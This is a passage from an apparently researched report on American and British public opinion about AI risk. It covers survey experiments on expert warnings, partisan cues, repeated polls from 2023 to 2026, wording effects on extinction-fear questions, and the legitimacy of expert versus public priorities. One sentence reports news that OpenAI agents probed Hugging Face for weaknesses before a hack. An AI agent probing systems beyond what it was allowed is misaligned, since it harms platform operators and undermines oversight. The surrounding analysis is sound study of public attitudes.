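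The 9.74-point estimate is less certain than the comparison between labels. Everyone read a message, so there was no untreated group. The researchers also reminded people of their first answer when they answered again, so some may have guessed that they were expected to change it. Gallegos and colleagues chose subjects on which people had weak opinions. The risk of extinction from AI is more familiar than importing medicines, though less familiar than jobs, so a warning about it would probably have a smaller effect.

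### From opinion to action

People who change their answers in a survey do not necessarily do anything afterwards. Gallegos and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to share the message, and the average answer was between 44 and 46 out of 100 whichever label they saw. This measured only what they intended to do, and the message test of October 2025 likewise asked people to imagine acting. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that researchers should track behaviour, such as joining or donating to campaign groups.

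The most popular theme in that test may not lead to the most action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected a threat to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message about jobs could therefore prove more popular than one about extinction, yet mainly encourage people to retrain.

Seismic's five-country survey divided respondents into 20 groups according to their answers to 15 questions. To find people who would do more than express concern, the researchers picked out five groups that combined worry about AI or exposure to it at work with a greater tendency to take civic action. One group, which Seismic calls "World Guardians", consists of relatively affluent, socially progressive people who vote and sign petitions. Because the researchers chose these groups partly for being active, the groups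 are useful to a campaign looking for volunteers but cannot show that concern about AI makes people more active.

Opposition to data centres shows how a local stake can turn concern into a priority. EconoTimes reports that in a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 91% of adults considered AI guardrails important and 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. In a Gallup poll the next month, 30% of registered voters said data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress. Voters who do not rank AI among their top two issues may still vote on a nearby data centre, whose noise and electricity use they can picture, even if they have no view on extinction.

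Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, suspect that a crisis would do more than any message to raise AI's importance to voters. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls did not show how badly ending the constitutional right would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. In their AI poll, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain says are the two most exposed to AI. This fits the idea that people want action once they see the effects, though voters may also just value those jobs more.

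Even if campaigners accept the results of the message test, public pressure over jobs or children may not lead to rules that reduce catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues hope it will, because a law prompted by suicides linked to chatbots could require safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. These measures could also apply to more dangerous systems. They admit that such a campaign could instead lead only to age limits for chatbots, which would not help control a much more capable system.

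## How party politics changes the effect of expert warnings

Many people already feel loyal to a political party when they hear an expert warn about AI. If that party's leaders take a position on AI, their followers may base their opinion on this party cue instead of the warning. In 2023, American liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to worry that AI might end humanity, but by September 2026 liberals were far more likely to. Research on party cues, most of it about other subjects, suggests how politics could have produced this split.

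### How a party cue can displace an expert signal

Suppose a voter reads that leading scientists think AI threatens human survival, then hears their party's leader dismiss the idea. The voter may weigh the leader's view against the scientists' warning and end up less worried. Alternatively, the voter may ignore the scientists altogether because the party has settled the question. The party cue *displaces* the expert signal only if the voter ignores the warning. A simple equation shows the difference:

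concern = a + w·W + p·P + d·W·P

W is 1 for people who read the warning and 0 for everyone else. P is 1 for people who heard the leader dismiss it and 0 for everyone else. The number a is average concern among people who neither read the warning nor heard the dismissal, w is the effect of the warning, p is the effect of the dismissal, and d is how much the dismissal changes the effect of the warning.

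Suppose, with invented numbers, that concern starts at 50 on a 100-point scale, the warning alone adds 6 points and the leader's dismissal alone takes away 9. The change in the warning's effect when people also hear the dismissal is d. If d is zero, people who hear both average 47 and those who hear only the leader average 41, so the warning still adds 6 points. If the dismissal fully cancels the warning's effect, d is −6 and both groups average 41. Concern falls below 50 in both cases, so a fall in a poll does not show whether the warning still had an effect.

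Some of the best evidence that voters follow their leaders comes from Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012). Lenz used panel surveys, which question the same people several times, to see whether opinions or loyalties came first. In the 2000 presidential election, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions, which pay for state pensions, in the stock market. As the campaign drew attention to the plan, voters' opinions of it came to match their choice of candidate more closely. Many had learned where the candidates stood and adopted the position of the one they already preferred, while few had switched to the candidate who shared their opinion.

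In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock argued that people rely on party cues partly because they rarely know much else about a policy. In two experiments, participants read news-style articles about changes to public health care. Bullock randomly varied what the changes would do and which party's politicians supported them. The policy's content affected opinions at least as much as the party cues did, and the cues did not seem to make participants think less about the policy.

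Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) tested displacement more directly in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. They wrote 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and 4,531 American partisans each judged about five issues. The researchers randomly varied whether participants read a message and whether they learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position often moved opinion more than the message did. But the message had about the same effect whether or not people knew their leader disagreed, so d was close to zero.

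These findings are compatible because the studies put people in different situations. Lenz studied campaigns, in which voters hear a lot from leaders but little detail about policy, while Bullock and Tappin's team had participants read the details. Outside an experiment, a party cue can therefore outweigh policy details simply because people encounter it more often. The 2023 extinction statement would be especially easy for a party leader to counter, since it gave readers famous names but no argument. However, all three studies measured support for policies, and people may follow their party less closely when judging how dangerous something is.

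### Beliefs about jobs that parties could exploit

Party leaders can use existing disagreements as well as create new ones. In November 2023, the political scientist Sophie Borwein and four colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians for *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, which *Public Opinion Quarterly* published in 2026. They asked what AI would do to prices, product quality, wages and hiring, then used latent class analysis to group people with similar patterns of answers. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, lists the four groups: "Complementers" expected AI to help workers, "Substituters" expected it to replace them, "Skeptics" doubted its promised effects, and "Uncertains" did not know what to expect.

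People who saw AI as a threat to workers preferred policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. They were also more likely to support immigration restrictions, taxes on automation and heavy regulation of AI. Beliefs about AI followed existing party divisions, and Borwein and colleagues concluded that politicians could easily exploit them.

Substituters' preferences combine restricting immigration, a policy associated with the American right, with two policies more typical of the left. Either party could therefore appeal to substituters by blaming job losses on its usual opponents, whether immigrants or large companies, without mentioning AI's technical dangers. An economist's warning about jobs might then sound like support for one party's programme.

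The study cannot show that parties caused the divisions. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, suggests that voters adopt their leaders' views when they apply familiar political ideas to new technology. But the survey took place only once, when the parties had said little about AI and jobs, so voters may instead have drawn on older beliefs about business, unions and government. Learning which came first would require a panel like the ones Lenz used. Magistro and two colleagues have begun a two-year project to track how these beliefs change.

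### Why politicians' statements did not polarize voters

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found that AI and automation barely featured in party platforms or parties' social media posts in Europe and the United States, which is surprising if the divisions were so easy to exploit. To find out why, they ran a preregistered experiment in October and early November 2024 with 11,418 adults in the United States (3,979), Germany (3,701) and Italy (3,738).

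Participants read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted job losses and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly to continue. They then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements.

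| Response | No statement | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted politicians to intervene | 64% | −2.6 points | +4.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Willing to sign a petition | 45% | −3.0 points | −3.5 points | No reliable change |

The statements changed what people wanted from politicians, but none made people more willing to act. About 3% of all participants signed a petition on the website. Of these, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

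The statements also tended to weaken people's earlier beliefs. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who started out pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. Responses did not differ reliably by political ideology or country. Battiston and colleagues infer that politicians have little to gain from an extreme position on AI as long as most voters prefer a moderate one and nobody knows whom the technology will help or hurt. They also cite an earlier finding by Borwein's team that promises to protect workers persuaded fewer people when the threat was AI than when it was immigration or offshoring.

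The experiment is better at explaining why politicians had hesitated than at predicting what would happen if they stopped. The fictitious politician had no party, so participants had no party cue to follow or reject. "Polarization" in this study meant the balance between optimistic and pessimistic petitions, not the distance between parties. The effects on policy views had also disappeared when the team questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. A real party, which voters already like or dislike, would repeat its message for months.

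### A split in one poll and a tie in another

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the clearest sign of a political divide over AI. It seems to conflict with the Pew Research Center findings in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025).

| Question and group | 2023 | June 2025 | September 2026 |
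|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could end humanity: liberals | 42% | | 61% |
| Concerned that AI could end humanity: conservatives | 45% | | 44% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life: Democrats | 46% | 51% | |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life: Republicans | 59% | 50% | |

Both sets of figures can be right because they measure different attitudes. A conservative who dislikes chatbots in schools may be more concerned than excited about AI and still think human extinction is far-fetched. A liberal may be excited about AI in medicine and also fear that it will escape human control. The groups compared are also different. Anderson and Bishop count independents who lean towards a party as members of it, while YouGov's comparison leaves out moderates, so liberals and conservatives are likely to be further apart than Democrats and Republicans are.

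By the time of the June 2025 tie, Republican concern had fallen by 9 points in two years while Democratic concern had risen by 5, so Democrats may now be more worried than Republicans. When Pew asked again in June 2026, 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited, but *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks this result down by age, not party. If the two parties were the same size, the 52% average could come from a tie or from 58% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans.

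Other surveys suggest that the gap opened late in 2025 or early in 2026. In the October 2025 survey that Travis M. describes, political alignment had no reliable effect on overall concern, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) used a Gallup panel of workers and found no reliable party difference in how likely they thought AI was to displace their jobs until the end of 2025. By the first quarter of 2026, the gap was 4.2 percentage points.

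The size of the partisan divide in 2026 depends on the question asked. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a mid-September poll of 1,007 likely voters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also dates from September, and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed in October.

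| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the country will be negative (Annenberg) | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| AI needs more regulation (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

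Most Republicans want more regulation and put safety first, but fewer of them call the risks very serious. That gap might be smaller if YouGov's figures also included people who called the risks somewhat serious. In Engagious's summer 2026 focus groups, conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy.

Some people accept that AI is dangerous but disagree about what to give up to avoid the danger. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that most respondents in a September *Politico* poll thought AI might destroy humanity, yet they were split over whether to slow it down at the risk of falling behind other countries. Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize a lead over countries such as China. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that American rules would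 not bind China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. An expert who persuades these voters that AI is dangerous may therefore make them more eager to win the AI race.

### Possible causes of the split

Conservatives' fear of extinction did not rise, although Republicans have become more trusting of AI companies. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that the share with little or no confidence that companies will develop and use AI responsibly fell among Republicans from 60% in 2024 to 53% in February 2026, and rose among Democrats from 59% to 65%. If trust in companies made people believe their warnings, Republicans should have become more alarmed. Distrust of the people giving the warnings might still explain why conservatives' fear did not rise, since company heads' warnings did little to persuade the conservatives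 in Engagious's July groups. But trust may instead reassure people that the companies will keep AI safe.

Views of the government changed even more. In 2024, when Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, under Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats felt that way. Democrats may fear extinction more because they have less confidence in the government to prevent it, which would be an effect of party politics even if no politician had mentioned extinction.

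*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes how Republican leaders in Congress twice failed to pass a measure that would stop states from regulating AI. Trump then ordered officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Liberals may have reacted by taking AI's dangers more seriously. *Polarizing Cues* (Nicholson, 2012) found that an endorsement from the other party's leader reduced people's support for a policy, while one from their own party's leader did not increase it. If opinions about AI's dangers work the same way, liberals' fear would rise while conservatives' stayed the same, as in YouGov's figures.

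Evidence that Republican voters follow the administration on AI is weak. In the September poll, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, although 42% thought Trump put innovation first and only 28% thought he put safety first. When asked about Trump's handling of AI, 42% did not know whether they approved. Lenz's account implies that voters must learn their leader's position before they can adopt it.

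Republicans have also moved against data centres, which the administration promotes. Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two 2026 surveys, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. Party cues, like expert sources, probably matter less when people can see the problem for themselves.

The parties' cues are not very clear either. Saunders argues in *AIPolitics 19* that AI divides donors, staff and policy specialists within each party, and that its effects on voters are slower and less certain. Voters also have no settled view of which party handles AI better. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a mid-September *New York Times*/Siena poll that gave Republicans a small lead. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant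 one.

Differences in media coverage could also have divided the public, but the available evidence suggests a divide in the opposite direction. Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning American outlets tended to stress extinction, which should have made their readers more afraid of it. Their study ended in October 2024, so supporting the media explanation would require evidence that coverage has changed since then.

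Differences in people's jobs and use of AI explain little of the split. According to Brookings (2026), 62 of the 100 US counties whose workers are most exposed to AI voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, mainly because of the kinds of jobs people do there. But Bloom and Makridis found that the new party gap in expected job loss was the only difference they could not attribute to education and occupation. Occupations also change too slowly to explain a gap that appeared within months.

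In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 28% of very conservative people used AI regularly, compared with 18% of very liberal people. In the Annenberg survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Even if the extra 10% of conservatives who use AI regularly would otherwise have been non-users, their use would lower the share of conservatives who expect a negative effect by only about 2.5 points (10% of the 25-point difference), while the gap between liberals and conservatives in fear of extinction is 17 points.

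### Evidence that would separate the causes

YouGov's figures cover only two dates, so they cannot show whether liberals' fear of AI rose before or after Trump returned to office. Monthly figures by ideology would help, especially around the first attempt to block state AI laws and the later executive order. Researchers could also check whether liberals have become more afraid of nuclear war and pandemics. If those fears rose just as much, general gloom about the government would explain the rise better than anything people have heard about AI.

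An experiment could test the role of the administration. Researchers would randomly show people an expert warning or no warning, and randomly tell them that Trump takes the danger seriously, that he dismisses it, or nothing about his view. If party cues cause the split, it should narrow among people told that Trump agrees with the experts. The experiment would also estimate d, how much the cue changes the warning's effect. To test the role of trust, researchers could vary whether a professor, a company head or a former employee gives the warning, but they would also need to measure beforehand how much each participant trusts that speaker.

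The media's role is harder to test because people choose their own news. Researchers could pay a random group of conservatives and liberals to spend a month following an outlet they normally avoid, then compare their fears with those of people who kept to their usual news. They should also ask participants to rank AI's risks, since the parties could agree on how dangerous AI is and still put different dangers first.

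The next change of president will provide another test. If liberals fear extinction because they distrust the people in charge, their fear should fall when a Democrat takes office, and conservatives' fear should rise. If liberals' fear comes from what they have learned about the technology, it should change much less.

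## What public opinion did when experts spoke out

Experiments measure how a warning affects people minutes after they read it. National polls measure opinion after people have spent weeks hearing warnings, replies and jokes about them, but nobody randomly assigned those people to hear any of it. If expert warnings change what the public fears, answers to the same poll question should differ before and after a major warning.

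Most surveys about AI measure opinion at only one point in time, according to Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on global problems. Pollsters have repeated only a few questions over a long enough period to compare the answers before and after expert warnings.

### The warnings and the repeated questions

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, and the extinction statement followed in May. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

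Experts issued two rounds of warnings in 2026. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, a researcher quit Anthropic in protest and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also called for slower development, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

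Two American poll questions allow a comparison across these dates. Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, and McClain and Park report the answers since 2021. Quinnipiac University asked in April 2025 and March 2026 whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives (Quinnipiac University, 2026), and asked again that September (Quinnipiac University Poll).

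| Warnings | Repeated question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and May 2023 | More concerned than excited (McClain and Park) | 38% (2022) | 52% (2023) |
| October 2025 | More concerned than excited (McClain and Park) | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| October 2025 | More harm than good (Quinnipiac University) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| July and September 2026 | More harm than good (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |

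The largest rise in concern, 14 points, coincides with both the letters of 2023 and the first months of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Concern then stayed between 50% and 52% for three years, and did not visibly change after the call of October 2025.

The average held steady, but younger and older adults moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55%, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. National warnings reach both age groups, so they do not obviously explain why one became more worried and the other less. Expectations about jobs may explain part of the rise among the young. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, although it also rose slightly in the older group, from 69% to 72%.

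In the Quinnipiac poll, the share expecting more harm than good from AI did rise by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. The share with no opinion fell by 7 points and the share expecting more good than harm fell by 4, so much of the change probably came from undecided people making up their minds. The call to prohibit superintelligence came during this period, but opinion also soured on subjects it did not mention. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, and the share who expected fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. A general change of mood explains this better than one letter about superintelligence does.

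That change of mood came before the warnings of summer and autumn 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports the same shift in polling by Bentley University and Gallup, published by July 2026, in which the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. Most of the worry in that September's polls was there before the company heads spoke, though anyone who looks only at those polls may credit them for it.

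### Fear of extinction from 2023 to 2026

Neither question in the table is about extinction, so the answers are a poor detector for the warnings that experts were actually giving.

The table shows the shares of Americans who told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The figures come from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, which reports YouGov's late 2024 results, and from YouGov (2026).

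| When | Adults surveyed | Concerned about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The 2026 poll has a margin of error of 3.8 points, so the difference between 43% and 45% could be due to chance. The 2024 dip is probably real, since chance doesn't usually produce a 9-point gap between two polls of this size. The letters of 2023 may have raised fear of extinction, which then faded as the news moved on and returned as the warnings resumed. But the series begins six months after the extinction statement, so it can't show whether the statement raised fear. The dip also appears in only one poll, which could have been an odd sample.

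A warning about extinction should raise fear of extinction more than fear of losing one's job. In YouGov's polls, the share of workers concerned that AI would eliminate their job or reduce their hours hardly changed, at 35% in July 2023, 34% in August 2024, 35% in 2025 and 36% in spring 2026. Fear of extinction fell and rose again while this concern stayed flat, which is roughly what one would expect if talk of catastrophe affected fear of extinction in particular.

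Quinnipiac's figures weaken this comparison. The share of employed Americans concerned that AI might make their job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. If those numbers are right, worry about jobs fell and then rose much as fear of extinction did, and the two may have had a common cause.

New YouGov figures published in September 2026 show that the rise since 2023 on the extinction question was among liberals, not conservatives. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after what the firm described as a week of warnings. A rise reported at such a time may have begun months earlier, as it did in the United States.

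### What a before-and-after comparison can identify

The change between two polls has three parts:

change = effect of the warning + effect of everything else + chance

A researcher can read off the effect of the warning only by knowing the other two. Chance is the easier one. The share of Americans expecting more harm than good fell by 2 points between March and September 2026. If each poll had a margin of error of 3.5 points, the margin for the difference would be

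√(3.5² + 3.5²) = 4.9

and the true change could be anything from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 3. A modest effect of the September warnings would fit inside that range.

Accounting for everything else that affects opinion is harder, because the researcher has to estimate how opinion would have changed if the experts had kept quiet. Quinnipiac University Poll cited recent warnings about rogue AI agents when it introduced its September 2026 results. On the day the *Politico* poll appeared, The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI agents had probed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for weaknesses two months before a major hack. A person who became frightened that month may have been reacting to the agents rather than to Amodei.

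AI was also improving fast, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the warnings. Experts warn when something alarms them, and the public may learn about the same thing directly, through the news or their own use of AI. Warnings and public fear could then rise together even if nobody listened to the experts.

The public was also using AI more. The share of Americans who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a substantial rise in chatbot use since 2024, with about one adult in four using chatbots daily, although the wording of Pew's question changed in between.

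It is unclear whether wider use of AI makes people more or less worried about it. In a 2023 poll, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Yet heavy users in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's 2026 survey were the least likely to expect AI to harm the country. If use makes people more afraid of extinction, wider use could account for some of the rise in concern that warnings seem to have caused, but if it makes them more comfortable, it could have hidden an effect of the warnings. Frequent users in 2023 may also have been more concerned because early users tended to follow AI closely and had probably heard more of the warnings.

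Better designs reduce these problems. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 waves, in February–March and June–July. The second wave ended on July 19, nine days before the employees' letter, so the survey cannot measure the effect of that letter or anything later. It does show how much opinion drifts over four months without them. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 41.9% to 39.5%, a change well within chance (95% confidence interval −7.2 to +2.4 points). Comparing each person with their own earlier answer gave a fall of 1.4 points, with a narrower interval (−5.1 to +2.3).

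In the same survey, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 48.9% to 60.6%. The flat result on AI's overall effect therefore does not mean the survey was unable to detect a large change.

Individuals' expectations changed much more than the averages did. The correlation between a person's expectations of AI's effect in the first wave and in the second was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else. Many people became more worried or less worried, and these changes largely cancelled out, as Zaller's model would predict. The same person can therefore easily sound alarmed in one poll and calm in the next without any expert's influence. Surveying the same people in a third wave after September 2026 would test the effect of the warnings far better than surveying two separate samples.

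### The polls of September and October 2026

Several pollsters asked about catastrophe within weeks of the September warnings. The *Politico* poll, which Public First conducted online with 2,064 adults from September 13 to 15, asked how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune reports that 17% called it "almost certain", 20% significant and 26% moderate. Asked to choose, 48% wanted to pause development because AI was already "good enough", and 31% wanted to continue.

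CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026), published on September 18, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it, and they were optimistic about scientific advances.

In a Quinnipiac University poll published on September 30, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Independent safety standards had 86% support, even if they slowed development.

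In October, an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

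### How wording moves the level

YouGov's 45% from spring 2026 and Quinnipiac's 73% from September do not show that fear of extinction rose by 28 points in six months, because the two pollsters asked different questions. Other polls have asked about the same danger in other ways. Between February 18 and March 1, 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 Americans whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI. YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. YouGov also asked 1,287 British adults whether AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity.

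| What the question asked | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity | YouGov, Britain | 75% |
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | *Politico*, September 2026 | 63% |
| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 45% |
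| Concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | YouGov, February–March 2026 | 41% |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |

The order of the rows follows the strength of the claim. Almost anyone can agree that something "could potentially" threaten survival, while the "will cause the end" wording measures worry about a definite outcome, and agreeing with "likely" means endorsing a forecast. *Politico*'s figure is the sum of the three answers above. Newspapers rounded it up to two-thirds.

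The answer options matter too. In YouGov's spring poll, 18% said they were not sure, whereas 98% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave a definite answer. Excluding the unsure raises YouGov's 45% to 55%, so this difference could explain about 10 points of the 28-point gap.

YouGov's September figures show that timing cannot explain the rest of the gap with Quinnipiac. That month, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. If liberals, moderates and conservatives each make up a third of adults, then even with every moderate concerned, the national figure would have been (61 + 100 + 44) ÷ 3, or 68%, still below Quinnipiac's 73%.

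The question about "a technology" ending humanity got a figure 4 points lower than the question about AI. It should have got the higher figure, because AI is a technology, and anyone who worries that AI will end humanity should also worry that a technology will. The gap could be chance, but a plausible explanation is that the word "AI" reminds people of films, headlines and famous scientists in a way that "a technology" doesn't. If so, polls on AI extinction partly measure how readily the name brings the warnings to mind.

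Making people choose between risks changes the result most. In 2023, YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 70% thought the same of nuclear weapons. When people could pick only three causes in August 2025, 16% picked AI and 55% picked nuclear war. AI's share was nearly two-thirds lower than in 2023, while nuclear war's was about a fifth lower. The two lists differed and the polls were two years apart, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many people who think AI could well wipe out humanity have thought about it less than about nuclear war.

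### Following, resisting or accepting

If the public were following the experts, concern about catastrophe would rise more than other worries after a warning, and people would also rank catastrophe higher when choosing between risks. Repeated polls offer a little support for the first part. In YouGov's polls, fear of extinction was higher in spring 2026 than in late 2024, while workers' worry about their jobs was level. But Quinnipiac's figures on job worries did change, and YouGov's low 2024 reading on extinction comes from one sample.

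The second part has no support. In spring 2026, YouGov asked about 15 other possible effects of AI. It found that 63% of people were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 54% about losing privacy, 45% about AI replacing jobs and 37% about AI reinforcing bias, the lowest of the 15. Only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race. That figure was also 18% in November 2023, so the most worried group had not grown, even after the call to prohibit superintelligence.

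The public as a whole does not seem to have been resisting the warnings in 2026, since large majorities say they are concerned when asked a mild question. Conservatives come closer to resisting, because their answers to YouGov's question were almost the same in September 2026 as in 2023. Pollsters did not ask what people had already heard, so the polls cannot show whether conservatives rejected the warnings or had absorbed them by 2023. Some Americans doubted the motives of the people giving the warnings, but about half thought that the AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying.

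The polls are most consistent with people accepting the warnings but keeping their own ranking of risks. In September, 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival, yet a majority feared human misuse more than autonomous AI. The closest thing to a before-and-after measure of priority is Gallup's open-ended question, in which computers and technology stayed at 1% from August to September 2026. Gallup may have finished many of its September interviews before the warnings spread, so October's figure would be a stronger test.

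High concern and an unchanged ranking of risks could also mean that people never took in the warnings and had been uneasy about AI all along. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune, said his main concern was job losses, including his own, and he pictured self-driving trucks running day and night. He then brought up the film *Terminator*, in which machines turn on people, and said he could do nothing to control where AI was heading. An expert may have persuaded him that machines could be dangerous, but he mentioned only the film.

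Quinnipiac could help separate these accounts by repeating its question about human misuse and autonomous AI word for word. If the share who fear autonomous AI more grew from 33% to a majority after another round of warnings, and fear of misuse by people fell, the public would be changing its priorities and not only its level of worry.

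## Whose priorities should guide policy when experts and the public differ

Polls suggest that many people accept warnings about AI but keep their own ranking of its dangers, so governments have to decide whose ranking to follow. An AI regulator with a hundred inspectors could send most of them to investigate scams, biased hiring software and chatbots that harm children. It could instead have most of them test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities, as many of the experts who issue warnings would prefer. Some people will object whichever it chooses, and whether their complaint is fair depends partly on what makes a decision legitimate.

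### Two meanings of legitimacy

Political scientists often call a rule legitimate if the people it binds think it is rightful, and surveys can measure how many do. This sense of the word can be called *legitimacy as acceptance*. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) use the word this way in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* when they argue that AI rules that fit public preferences are more likely to win trust and compliance.

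Philosophers more often mean *legitimacy as a moral standard*, which depends on whether people have good reason to accept a decision, whatever they think of it. Public opinion can differ from this standard. For example, most voters may be content with a welfare algorithm that wrongly accuses a small minority of fraud, or resent a fair rule because they have misunderstood it.

Expertise alone does not give anyone the right to decide for others. A surgeon who knows which operation a patient needs still has to ask for consent. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund answers the would-be expert ruler with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Thomas Christiano, another philosopher of democracy, bases the right to decide on equality. People disagree about what is good for them and for society, and giving each of them an equal say is a way of publicly treating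 them as equals. On this view, a government that simply obeyed a group of AI scientists might choose well and still wrong everyone else. Obeying the latest poll would not clearly be better, because respondents answer in seconds and may never have heard the other side.

### The case for correcting public fear

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case for giving experts more weight in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that people judge a danger partly by how easily they can picture it, and that strong emotion makes them neglect its probability. In one of his experiments, law students said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, they offered much more to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 than 1 in a million. When he described it in gruesome detail, the tenfold difference in probability affected their offers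 less. Governments that respond to every vivid fear will therefore spend money that could have saved more lives elsewhere.

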